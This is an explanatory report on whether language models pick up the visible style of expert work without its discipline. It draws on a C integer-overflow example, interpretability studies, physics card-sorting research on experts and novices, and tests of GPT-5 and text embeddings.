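# Do Language Models Learn the Visible Style of Expert Work Without Its Underlying Discipline?

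## What separates expert style from expert discipline

A language model is a program that learns from large collections of text to produce its own text, including computer code, legal drafts and medical advice. Experts wrote much of the text it learns from, and their work has a recognisable style, which includes the vocabulary, the layout and the precautions that people in the field habitually take. Experts also understand the reasons for these precautions, so they can judge which ones a given job needs. Researchers disagree about how much of this reasoning a model learns along with the style. The answer bears on how far people can trust code that models write, and on whether developers can teach a model good conduct by showing it examples.

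A single line of C shows the difference. In C, programmers reserve memory by hand, by calling a function named malloc with the number of bytes they want:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The line reserves room for n integers of (usually) 4 bytes each. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found this pattern in the output of all seven models they tested, in a study that judged 55.8% of 3,500 code samples vulnerable. The trouble lies in the multiplication. On a machine with 32-bit arithmetic, a size is a whole number between 0 and 2^32 − 1, and a product too large for that range wraps round, as a clock does after twelve: the machine keeps only the remainder after division by 2^32. Take n = 2^30 + 1, a little over a billion. Then

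n × 4 = 2^32 + 4, which wraps to 4.

So malloc reserves 4 bytes, enough for one integer, and reports success. The loop that fills the array writes its second integer past the end of the block and keeps writing until the input runs out or the machine halts the program. An attacker who controls the input can use those writes to run their own code. MITRE's *CWE-680*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this sequence, which has occurred in software that people relied on for security. MITRE's *CWE-190* reproduces code from OpenSSH 3.3, a program for secure remote login, that multiplies a count from a network message by 4. A count of 1,073,741,824 (2^30) gives a product of 0.

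On a 64-bit machine the same line wraps only if n reaches 2^62, so whether it is dangerous in practice depends partly on the machine. Blain and Noiseux assumed 32-bit arithmetic in their check.

The repair takes one comparison:

```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int))
    return NULL;              /* n integers would not fit */
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

SIZE_MAX is the largest size the machine can express, here 2^32 − 1. Dividing it by 4 and rounding down gives 2^30 − 1, so the function rejects our n before allocating any memory. The comparison uses division because division cannot wrap. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University includes this check in its C coding standard, under the rule *INT30-C. Ensure that unsigned integer operations do not wrap*.

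Now consider a longer version, which many readers would take for the work of a careful programmer:

```c
/* Reads count integers from a file into a new array.
   Returns NULL on failure. The caller frees the array. */
int *read_values(FILE *in, size_t count)
{
    int *values = malloc(count * sizeof(int));
    if (values == NULL) {
        return NULL;          /* out of memory */
    }
    for (size_t i = 0; i < count; i++) {
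        if (fscanf(in, "%d", &values[i]) != 1) {
            free(values);     /* bad input: clean up */
            return NULL;
        }
    }
    return values;
}
```

The code has comments, tidy names, a check that malloc succeeded (the "null check") and a clean exit on bad input, but it still has the original defect. The null check doesn't catch it because malloc did succeed in reserving 4 bytes. Debian's *MALLOC(3)* manual page lists this combination, a multiplication with no overflow check followed by a null check, as one to avoid.

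The comments, the names and the null check are surface features, which are properties that anyone can read directly off the work or the problem, such as its objects, keywords, layout or a familiar code pattern. The underlying principle is the law, rule or reason that determines what a correct solution must do. Here, the principle is that the block must be at least as large as what the program will put in it. Psychologists who study how experts and novices sort problems also call the underlying principle deep structure. Discipline means applying a principle wherever it is needed, even when no surface feature signals the need. A norm is a standard that good work in a field is expected to meet. The norm here is memory safety, which means that a program never reads or writes memory it is not entitled to use. In *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025), the US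 cybersecurity agency CISA described breaches of memory safety as "serious risks to national security and critical infrastructure".

The overflow check is a surface feature, not the discipline itself, and it can be present in code that fails. One of SEI's examples of bad code tests for both overflow and null, but the malloc call between the tests multiplies by the size of the wrong type, so on many machines the block is too small. Safe code may also contain no check at all. The Linux manual page *malloc(3)* recommends no comparison for calloc(n, size), which does the multiplication itself and returns an error on overflow. Some old versions of calloc did not, according to SEI, so the expert still has to know which library is in use. The written rule also exempts cases where the programmer can tell in advance that no wrapping will occur, such as when both numbers are constants. Counting overflow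 checks is therefore a poor way to measure whether a programmer or a model understands what the checks are for.

### How training could reward the look

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the token that came next more probable. Training rewards a correct prediction equally however the model arrived at it. Blain and Noiseux suspect that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks overflow guards, and they offer this as an explanation without having surveyed the code. If they are right, the unguarded line is the best prediction, even for a model that understands wrapping perfectly.

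Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, often demonstrations of the output or behaviour the developer wants. Suppose every demonstration places the SIZE_MAX comparison before malloc. A model could match them all by learning when a size might wrap, or by learning only that a certain kind of "if" line comes before a certain kind of malloc line. The first is harder to learn, and the demonstrations alone don't favour it.

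In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. If the tests only try n = 10, guarded and unguarded code earn the same grade. A hurried human grader may well prefer read_values to a shorter function that is safe. But a test that tries n = 2^30 + 1 under 32-bit arithmetic distinguishes guarded from unguarded code, so this kind of training can reward discipline when the scorer checks cases where undisciplined work fails.

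These are reasons why training could teach a model the style of expert work without its discipline. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one tests.

### What a test might establish

Someone who says a model "knows about" integer overflow could mean one of four things. The model may produce the pattern, writing the SIZE_MAX comparison when asked for a function that reads n integers. It may be able to state the rule and explain, when asked, why multiplying without the check is dangerous. It may apply the rule when reminded, adding the check if the request includes a phrase such as "guard against integer overflow". Or it may apply the rule unprompted in an unfamiliar case, which is the most demanding of the four claims.

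A held-out test uses cases that differ from the training cases, and its usefulness depends on how they differ. If the training cases contain malloc(n * sizeof(int)), a better test than another function with the same call is malloc(len + 1), which programmers write to copy a piece of text along with the marker that ends it. This call has no multiplication or sizeof, but if len is 2^32 − 1, the sum wraps to 0 and the copy overruns the block just as before. A model that checks for overflow only when it sees a multiplication will miss it.

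Only unprompted use of a rule in unfamiliar cases counts as discipline as defined above. Success at the others is still worth knowing about, particularly because a model can do well at one and badly at another. The knowledge-application gap is the difference between how well a model states or recognizes a rule and how reliably its work follows that rule.

People also fail to apply rules they can state. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites earlier work by Lupyan in which people who could correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones often misclassified 798 as odd. Studdiford and Lupyan also tested 142 people and 46 models on short everyday scenarios. When soup was on a table and somebody turned on the stove, both people and models tended to miss that the soup would get colder, though they did well when the soup was on the stove. People averaged 71%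 correct across all the scenarios, and the strongest models scored higher. An error therefore does not by itself prove that a person or model lacks the relevant principle. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a mind or system can represent, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion, and poor performance may hide sound competence. In practice, though, a lapse in code can still overwrite memory even if the model that wrote it has the competence to avoid the error.

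In this report, a model has internalized a norm if it has learned to follow it in unfamiliar cases as well as in cases like those in training. This definition concerns behaviour and does not imply that the model is conscious or cares about the norm.

### Two answers

The best evidence for the view that models mainly copy appearances comes from systems that predict accurately but fail to learn the law behind what they predict. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely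 proportional to the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and some left out distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that was given the masses, positions and velocities.

Language models can also be drawn strongly to a familiar form of words when the content no longer fits it. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. One original has a cowboy ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday (Friday is the horse). In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to solve. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, mostly because they kept inventing tricks. A group of 100 adults showed the reverse pattern,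 scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered riddles. The better a model could recite a riddle from memory, the worse it did on the altered version. However, the models answered without extended reasoning, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the literal reading in the large majority of altered cases.

The opposing view is that good prediction forces a model to learn principles, because at some point a rule is more compact than a list of cases. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, base their argument on studies of the inner workings of networks. In one, researchers trained a small transformer on addition that wraps round at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. This is the arithmetic of the malloc example with 113 in place of 2^32. The network first memorized its training sums and failed on new ones. After about 10,000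 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. The researchers could see that this was because the network had learned to treat numbers as rotations of a circle and add the angles. However, the network was trained only on sums, and it made the transition only when training also penalized large weights, which favours compact solutions.

Results on full-sized language models suggest the same thing. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) described invented languages with unusual rules to several models, without giving sample sentences. Copying familiar word patterns would often have led to wrong answers, yet the models' answers moved in the direction the rules required and sometimes matched a difficult answer key exactly. This is hard to explain by mimicry alone. However, it shows only that the models can apply a rule stated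 in the prompt, which is much less than noticing unprompted that a rule is needed.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the planetary result to the way the data was encoded by Vafa and colleagues, who had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, a transformer learned to fit Kepler's ellipses. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it began to compute forces, as Newton did. I think this seriously qualifies the pessimistic reading, though the researchers who chose those settings already knew which law they hoped to find.

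Both camps have studied models trained on the board game Othello. Beckmann and Queloz recount experiments on a network that learned the game from lists of moves alone. Researchers found a record of the board inside the network, and when they altered that record, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the same game and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed the correct set of legal moves. Both findings can be true, since the training rewards only a board accurate enough for the next legal move.

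Hardly anyone needs to defend either view in its extreme form. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about language models and linguistics, states that today's models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", which leaves room for some reliance on them. Beckmann and Queloz hold that shortcuts survive alongside more principled mechanisms, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task. A model might have the mechanisms to work out that (2^30 + 1) × 4 wraps to 4, and still complete the malloc line the way most C programmers have written it.

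## Experiments on how human experts and novices see problems

The idea that experts look past the surface of a problem comes largely from research on people learning physics. An introductory course teaches only a few laws, but its problems apply them to many different objects, such as pulleys, springs and ramps. Two people can therefore understand every word of a problem and still classify it differently.

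Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied this disagreement by asking people to group 24 physics problems by how they would solve them. The problems, each typed on an index card, came from a standard textbook, three from each of eight chapters on mechanics (the physics of forces and motion). The researchers counted eight advanced doctoral students in physics as experts. The eight novices were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Nobody could use pencil and paper, so the sorters had to judge each problem without solving it. Everyone then sorted the cards again, and the second sort closely matched the first, which suggests that people were not grouping the problems at random.

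Experts and novices sorted the physics problems into similar numbers of groups, 8.4 and 8.6 on average, but they grouped different problems together. Seven of the eight novices put together two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired one of those problems with a problem about a spring, because conservation of energy (the law that energy changes form while the total stays the same) solves both. The four labels that covered most of the experts' problems were Newton's second law, energy, momentum and angular motion. For the novices, they were angular motion, springs, inclined planes, and velocity and acceleration.

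The division between experts and novices was not complete. Two experts made a group for springs, and two novices made one for momentum. Novices also did more than match words, since all eight paired two problems about spinning disks even though one of the problems described a merry-go-round.

Experts took longer than novices on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. Chi and colleagues suggest that experts had to infer the forces and energies from the objects in a problem before they could categorize it. A novice who sorts by objects such as ramps can categorize a problem as soon as they see a ramp in it.

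### Crossing surface features with principles

The piles people made from the textbook problems didn't always show whether they had sorted by what the problems depicted or by the laws that solved them. Angular motion was among the top four labels for both groups, but a person might make that pile because something spins in every problem or because the laws of rotation solve them all. Similarly, if most of the ramp problems in a book call for the same law, sorting by ramps and sorting by law produce much the same piles.

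Chi and colleagues put together a new set of 20 problems that crossed surface features with physical laws. The set forms a rough grid. Each row holds problems about one kind of object, such as pulleys, springs or ramps, and each column holds problems that call for one kind of law, concerning force, energy or momentum. Some problems fitted more than one place. Sorting by object groups the problems by row, while sorting by law groups them by column, so the two methods produce different groups, which they may not do with ordinary problems. The malloc(len + 1) case similarly separates surface features from underlying principles in memory safety.

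The clearest case is a pair of problems that differ only in the question at the end. A man of mass M₁ holds a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block of mass M₂, and he descends from a height X. One problem asks for the tension T in the rope. The natural method is to write Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, for the man and for the block:

M₁g − T = M₁a

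T − M₂g = M₂a

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and a is the acceleration that the man and the block share. Eliminating a gives T = 2M₁M₂g / (M₁ + M₂). The other problem asks how fast the man is moving when he hits the ground. Now the rope hardly matters. The man gives up energy M₁gX in falling, the block gains M₂gX in rising, and the difference goes into their motion. If they start from rest,

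(M₁ − M₂)gX = ½(M₁ + M₂)v²

and v, the speed, follows at once. A pulley appears in both problems, but it doesn't tell the solver which law to use.

This pair also shows why the scoring is difficult. The two force equations give the acceleration as well as the tension, and v² = 2aX then gives the same speed as the energy method. A physicist could therefore correctly file both problems under Newton's second law. The assistant who assembled the set for Chi and colleagues solved some of the problems both ways and listed each under the law that he thought gave the simplest or most elegant solution. For *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, Mason and Singh (2011) asked several physics professors about that criterion. The professors disagreed, and many held that any correct method should count as expert. Mason and Singh decided not to repeat this part of the work.

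Two of the 20 problems were traps for people who sort by vocabulary. Chi and colleagues worded them in terms of energy, although the main principle was conservation of momentum (mass times velocity). A similar problem might describe a 1 kg lump of clay with 8 joules of kinetic energy, the energy of motion, that hits a 3 kg block at rest on smooth ice and sticks to it, and ask how fast they move off. The clay arrives at 4 metres per second, so it has 4 units of momentum. The total momentum stays the same, so the combined 4 kg moves at 1 metre per second. The energy wording invites the solver to assign all 8 joules to the combined mass and answer 2 metres per second, which is wrong because the clay loses energy as it squashes.

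A novice who had taken one mechanics course put both trap problems in a group called "Conservation of Energy", and so did a fourth-year physics student. One of these problems is a poor test because solving it requires both energy and momentum, so the novice's label was half right. An expert, a physicist who had often taught the subject, first took the other for an energy problem and then changed her mind.

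The crossed experiment was carefully designed, but its published data cover the sorts of only four people, one at each level of training. The novice sorted by objects, and one of his groups, "Always a block of some mass hanging down", mixed two force problems with two energy problems. The fourth-year student named laws but subdivided them by object, with separate groups for force problems involving springs, pulleys and ramps. A doctoral student sorted by law but misplaced four problems under the researchers' scheme. A professor matched the scheme on all but one problem, but he had already spent considerable time on the same problems for another task, thinking about how he would solve each one. These sorts fit the prediction well, but four people are too few to show how common each pattern is.

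### Knowing when a principle applies

Sorting shows which label a person chooses, but not what the label brings to mind. Chi and colleagues therefore gave two experts and two novices 20 labels, and three minutes per label to say everything they could about such problems and how to solve them.

For "inclined plane", one novice talked at length about the angle of the slope, the mass of the block, its height and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy at the very end. One of the experts began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, and the conditions for using each. She then described the planes and blocks in much the same terms as the novice.

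The difference became plainer when the researchers rewrote the statements as if-then rules. The other expert had a rule to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth, and another to use the work done by friction if it is rough. Most of the novices' rules were for finding a quantity, such as a mass or a coefficient of friction. Several, like "if the block is at rest," had no "then" part. So a novice could name the right principle without having linked it to the conditions for using it, and discipline depends on that link. The sample was only two experts and two novices, and the researchers did the rewriting themselves.

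In a further study, Chi and colleagues had two experienced physics teachers and two students with A grades in mechanics think aloud about the crossed problems. Each person had to state a "basic approach" to every problem and the features that suggested it. The teachers answered with laws and agreed on nearly all 20 problems. The students either described problem solving in very general terms, such as working out what was happening and relating things to each other, or went straight to detailed equations.

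The students and teachers also cited different features. The students pointed to friction, gravity, pulleys and ramps. The teachers mentioned things like "before and after situations" and the absence of outside forces, which a reader has to infer because the text of a problem seldom states them. In one problem, a girl on a still merry-go-round throws a rock. A teacher could see a moment before the throw, a moment after it, and no outside push or twist in between, so that momentum is conserved.

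A falling block shows what follows from this. The block, of mass M, drops from a height X onto a spring of stiffness k, and the question asks for the greatest compression, x. On reading that the block was dropped from a height, one teacher already suspected an energy problem. By the end she had equated the energy at the top with the energy in the spring. If X is the height above the spring, this comes to

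Mg(X + x) = ½kx²

One student connected falling with the formula F = Mg and the spring with F = −kx, noticed that both contained a force, and set the two equal. Apart from the sign, that gives x = Mg/k. Suppose the block weighs 1 kg, the spring has a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the drop is 0.75 metres, and g is rounded to 10. The energy equation gives a compression of 0.5 metres, while the student's equation gives 0.1. The student's figure is the compression at which the block could sit motionless on the spring, and it does not depend on the height of the fall. Both formulas are correct, but the student's only reason for equating them was that they shared a letter.

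Experts also pay attention to a problem's surface features. In another task, eight novices and eight experts (doctoral students) circled the words that helped them judge how hard each problem was. The two groups chose many of the same words, and the experts' words were nearly always a subset of the novices'. Experts apparently start from much the same words but infer more from them.

### Programs that break unwritten rules

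Psychologists soon asked the same questions about programmers. In *Knowledge Structures of Computer Programmers*, Adelson (1981) tested novices' and experts' memory for code. Novices tended to group lines by syntax, putting similar-looking statements together, whereas experts grouped them by what they did in a program. Robins and colleagues describe the same contrast in their review of research on learning to program, with experts organising their knowledge around functions and algorithms. This closely parallels the work on physics, since a loop, much like an inclined plane in a physics problem, can appear in programs with quite different purposes.

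Soloway and Ehrlich, in *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge*, proposed that expert programmers have two kinds of knowledge. One is a stock of "plans", which are stereotyped fragments of code for common jobs such as keeping a running total. The other is a set of "rules of programming discourse", unwritten conventions about how to put the fragments together. One such convention is that the name of a variable should match what it holds. A small example shows what happens when a program breaks it:

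```c
int max = 1000000;
for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++) {
    if (a[i] ___ max)
        max = a[i];
}
```

Suppose all ten numbers in the list are below a million, and a programmer has to fill the gap with either > or <. The right choice is <, which makes the loop find the smallest number. With >, the loop would never change max, because max starts at a million and no number in the list exceeds that. The name max is misleading because it suggests >.

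Soloway and Ehrlich asked novice and advanced programmers to fill in a missing piece of short programs, some of which followed programming conventions and some of which broke them. The advanced programmers did much better than the novices on the conventional programs but lost most of that advantage on the unconventional ones. Soloway and Ehrlich took this as support for their account, and it is good evidence that experts know and use the conventions.

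In effect, the unconventional programs varied appearance independently of function, as the physics problems did, and experience did little to prevent mistakes. Tracing the loop step by step would give the right answer whatever the variable was called, but many advanced programmers evidently trusted the familiar pattern. That part of their skill looks more like familiarity with how code is usually written than a grasp of principle, and a language model could pick up the same familiarity from a large collection of programs.

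The naming convention helps readers understand code faster because names are accurate, and relying on it is sensible when most programmers follow it. Soloway and Ehrlich's experiment shows that experts relied on the convention by default, but a wrong answer doesn't show that the programmer was unable to trace the loop.

### How well the physics result has held up

Surface features can mislead physics experts too. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people to judge which problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mainly on deep structure, but surface resemblance clearly made their judgements worse. Novices relied mainly on surface features but could use deep structure under some conditions. Evidently the same person can use both, and the balance depends on training and the problem.

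Later work also found a less distinct boundary between experts and novices. Mason and Singh asked about 400 introductory students, 21 doctoral students and 7 professors to sort 25 problems into groups. They graded each group as good, moderate or poor, and reserved "good" for groups based on physical principles. Students in a calculus-based course placed 34.4% of problems in good groups on average, against 18.7% for students in a comparable algebra-based course. The calculus students overlapped considerably with the doctoral students, whom Chi and colleagues had counted as experts. The gap between doctoral students and professors was larger. Mason and Singh concluded that expertise is a continuum with several dimensions, and that sorting measures one of them.

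Some of Mason and Singh's figures are hard to reconcile with Chi's original experiment. None of Chi's eight novices made a group for energy principles or for Newton's second law. Mason and Singh gave one of the algebra classes the seven problems that survive from Chi's original 24. On those seven alone, 31% of the students used energy principles and 18% used Newton's second law. Chi's novices were volunteers who had answered an advertisement, and they may have forgotten some of the material, whereas Mason and Singh tested students during the course.

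Interviews raised a further doubt about what a sort measures. One student preferred "friction" to "force" as a label because so many problems involve forces that "force" seemed vague. Some students who chose labels like this may well have known that Newton's second law would solve the problem, so a poor sort could hide what they knew. Professors sometimes judged quickly from familiar cues and assigned a problem to the wrong law, but they corrected themselves when Mason and Singh asked them to reconsider or to outline a solution.

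Attempts to repeat the card sort pose a more serious challenge. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports that these attempts fail more often than not, according to an informal survey of researchers, and that journals do not publish the failures. In their own experiment, Wolf and colleagues had 18 professors and 23 novices sort 50 problems. They measured the difference between two people's sorts as roughly the number of pairings of problems that would have to be added or removed to turn one sort into the other. Then they looked for the patterns that accounted for most of the differences. Kortemeyer has since given a card sort to the language model GPT-5, in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025).

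The largest source of variation was personal sorting habit, which differed among professors and novices alike, and expertise came second. "Stackers" made a few large piles and often put a problem in more than one of them, while "spreaders" made many small ones. Wolf and colleagues remark that the task may reveal more about how a person's office looks than about their physics. When researchers score sorts by their overall resemblance to an expert's, two experts who agree entirely about the physics could still get quite different scores if one of them likes small piles.

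Wolf and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Veldhuis that helps explain the failures. Veldhuis compared how 94 introductory students and 20 professors sorted four sets of problems. Two sets resembled ordinary textbook selections, including one modeled on Chi's, and he could draw no conclusion from them. In the other two, he crossed surface features with physical laws, using one of each per problem. The professors sorted these problems by law, as Chi and colleagues had found, but the novices sorted them in a more complicated way than by objects alone.

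Wolf's *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (2012) examines how much the choice of problems matters, using hundreds of thousands of random subsets of five or ten problems from the 50-problem data. In some subsets the experts and novices were almost indistinguishable, and in others they separated nearly completely. Subsets separated the groups better if they covered many chapters, called for varied kinds of work and contained easy problems. Easy problems probably help because a problem that baffles everybody does little to distinguish the groups. Wolf warns that analysing a subset is not the same as giving people fewer cards. Also, among so many subsets of data from 41 people, some will separate the groups well by luck.

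The effect seems real even though showing it takes a careful choice of problems, which Wolf calls "rigging". If surface and principle go together in most problems, people who use different methods will produce similar piles, and we should expect a null result. The methods can produce different piles on the crossed sets, and Veldhuis did find a difference there. But the experiments do not support the textbook version, in which novices see only objects, experts see only laws, and any handful of problems will show it. The contrast has nevertheless spread well beyond physics. *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise*, for instance, describes a test designed to tell whether people organise biology by type of organism or by deeper features.

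### Teaching novices to begin with the principle

If experts start from principles, novices might improve by doing the same. Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues (1988) tested this idea in *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise* with 42 undergraduates who had earned a B or better in mechanics. The students worked in three groups of 14, and all worked through the same 25 problems in five one-hour sessions.

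One group used a program that made them analyse each problem from the top down. Its opening menu offered four choices: Newton's second law or kinematics (the description of motion), angular momentum, linear momentum, and work and energy. Later menus depended on earlier choices. A student who picked energy had to decide whether the system conserved mechanical energy, which kinds of energy changed, and what the starting and final conditions were. The program never indicated whether the student's choices were right, and at the end it displayed whatever equations matched them. A comparison group searched a database of 178 equations by problem type, variable name or physics term, which is roughly how novices work. The third group used their textbook.

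Before and after the training, everyone took a test that applied the idea of crossing very strictly. Each item had a model problem and two others, and the student chose which of the two would have the more similar solution. Exactly one of them shared the model's principle. The researchers varied what else the options shared with the model, so they could predict how a person who looked only at surface features would score:

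| What the two options share with the model problem | Score when judging by surface only | Score when judging by principle |
|---|---|---|
| One shares the surface, the other the principle | 0% | 100% |
| One shares the surface, the other both | 50% | 100% |
| One shares nothing, the other the principle | 50% | 100% |
| One shares nothing, the other both | 100% | 100% |

A person who attends only to the surface averages 50% over equal numbers of each kind of item, the same as someone who guesses, but their scores differ in the top row.

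The group that began with principles rose from 56% to 66%, while the equation group stayed at 61% and the textbook group fell from 62% to 58%. On items where surface and principle pointed to different answers, the group that began with principles gained 17 percentage points. The change was statistically significant but modest, because this group had started lowest and finished only five points ahead of the equation group.

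On a problem-solving test like a final exam, the principle-first group went from 29% to 41%, the equation group from 36% to 45%, and the textbook group from 32% to 44%. No group improved significantly more than another, so Mestre and colleagues attributed the gains to practice. The principle-first students had become better at recognising which problems share a principle, but showed no extra improvement in using the principle to solve them. The recognition test was also much closer to what they had practised, since they had started each of the 25 problems by picking a principle from a menu.

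Mestre and colleagues blame the lack of feedback and the short training. Keystroke records support this explanation, because they show that the students analysed fewer than half of the practice problems correctly. The students had gone through an expert's steps in the right order without learning to make the choices an expert would make at each step.

Better problem solving seems to go with attention to principles. Hardiman and colleagues compared novices with the same amount of experience and found that those who reasoned more from principles also solved problems better, although stronger students may simply do more of both. *Constraining novices to perform expert-like problem analyses* (1992) provides more direct support from three experiments with principle-first analysis. The analysis again made novices' judgements of similarity more like those of experts, which the researchers traced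 to greater attention to deep structure. In the last experiment, they also found that such analysis can improve students' problem solving.

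## Sorting and similarity tests given to language models

Physics teachers have begun giving language models the tests they use on students. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Gerd Kortemeyer describes giving a card-sorting task to GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. He could not get the complete set of cards that Chi, Feltovich and Glaser used, so he used the 60 multiple-choice questions from the final exams of two semesters of introductory physics. He uploaded them all at once and told the model to group them by similarity of solution.

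GPT-5 sorted the problems into 18 categories. The largest, forces and Newton's laws, held eight problems. Others covered energy, momentum, rotation, circuits and optics, and one held a single exam item with no physics in it. GPT-5 made no category for "car problems" or for reading graphs, Kortemeyer's examples of sorting by surface features, and he concluded that the result was not novice-like.

That is fair, but it is weak evidence that the model sorted by principle. The exams were not designed to vary surface features independently of physical laws, and many of the categories could be chapter headings in a syllabus. The optics group combined polarization, lenses, resolution and total internal reflection. These problems all involve light, but lens and polarization problems need different equations, and the word "lens" is enough to put a problem under optics. The mechanics groups are stronger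 evidence, because the same blocks and ropes can appear in problems about force, energy or momentum. Still, only one model sorted the questions, and only once. No students or professors sorted them for comparison, and the published table leaves out one of the 60.

Kortemeyer also gave GPT-5 a problem that tempts students to put numbers into formulas too early. A 60 kg woman stands on a scale in an elevator. The elevator and scale together have a mass of 815 kg, and the cable pulls upward with a force of 9,410 newtons. What does the scale read? With m for the woman's mass, M for the total mass, T for the pull of the cable and N for the reading, Newton's second law gives

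T − Mg = Ma

N − mg = ma

and so N = mT/M, or about 645 newtons. The strength of gravity, g, has dropped out, so the reading would be the same on the Moon with the same pull on the cable. A toddler of 12 kg has a fifth of the woman's mass but does not produce a fifth of her reading, because the total mass changes too. GPT-5 worked in symbols, showed that g cancels and avoided both traps.

When Kortemeyer asked the model to act like an undergraduate, its wording became more casual but its method stayed the same. If the model had learned expert method only as part of an expert style, changing the style might also have changed the method. However, good undergraduates also solve this problem correctly, and Kortemeyer had published it about ten years earlier, so the model may have seen it in training. He did not report a card sort with the same instruction.

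### Comparing texts by their embeddings

Researchers who need to compare thousands of texts often use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained network computes from a text. Training adjusts the network so that texts used in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two embeddings x and y are is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

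Here x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |x| is the length of the vector x. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0.

In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) examined whether solutions with similar embeddings deserve similar marks. They used 992 handwritten solutions to four problems from a thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. GPT-5.4, instructed not to correct or grade anything, produced five text versions of each solution, ranging from a literal transcription to a prose account of what the student had done. Nine embedding methods then converted each version into numbers. Six were variants of one model, and two used the internal states of models specialised in mathematics.

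Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer compared the similarity of the embeddings with the closeness of the human marks for every pair of solutions to the same problem. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.142 for the literal transcriptions and 0.198 for structured descriptions under fixed headings. Even the most similar pairs differed in marks nearly as much as pairs picked at random. The researchers also used a program to group the solutions by embedding. In the best groupings, which they picked with hindsight, marks within a group still varied by about seven to nine points.

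Exam marks are only a rough guide to how a student approached a problem, though. Two students may each lose four points for unrelated mistakes, and two others may earn full marks by different methods, so an embedding that captured every student's approach perfectly could still correlate poorly with the marks. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer suggest comparing embeddings with marks on individual parts of the grading scheme, which would be a fairer test.

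They also built a small set of statements to find out what the embeddings were responding to. A Carnot engine is an idealised engine that takes heat Q_H from a source at temperature T_H, turns some of it into work W and passes the rest to something colder, at temperature T_C. The work is

W = Q_H (1 − T_C/T_H)

with temperatures in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. The researchers wrote five correct statements of this relationship in different words. They then made three false copies of each, which kept the wording but used Celsius temperatures, turned the ratio upside down, or mistook the rejected heat for the work. The errors are serious. An engine that takes in 1,000 joules at 500 kelvin and rejects heat at 300 does 400 joules of work. The false formulas give about 880, −667 and 600.

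Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer embedded the 20 statements with an OpenAI model and subtracted the average embedding to remove what all the statements had in common. On the plot, each correct statement lay beside its three false copies rather than near the other correct ones. They compare this to novices sorting by surface features. The comparison is a little loose, because all 20 statements concern the same principle, and a physicist asked to sort by principle could reasonably put them in one pile. The embeddings failed to separate true statements from false ones, which in some cases differed by two swapped letters.

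A closer equivalent of the card sort is BRIGHT, a set of search tasks. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes one part of it, in which a program must find solved problems that use the same theorem as a new one. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports scores out of 100, which are higher when correct matches appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On competition mathematics, keyword search scored 6.2 and one of the stronger embedding models scored 10.7. On questions about university-level theorems, they scored 10.4 and 38.4. Embeddings can evidently pick up some shared principles that keywords miss, but how much depends heavily on the kind of problem.

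### Why a considered answer can differ

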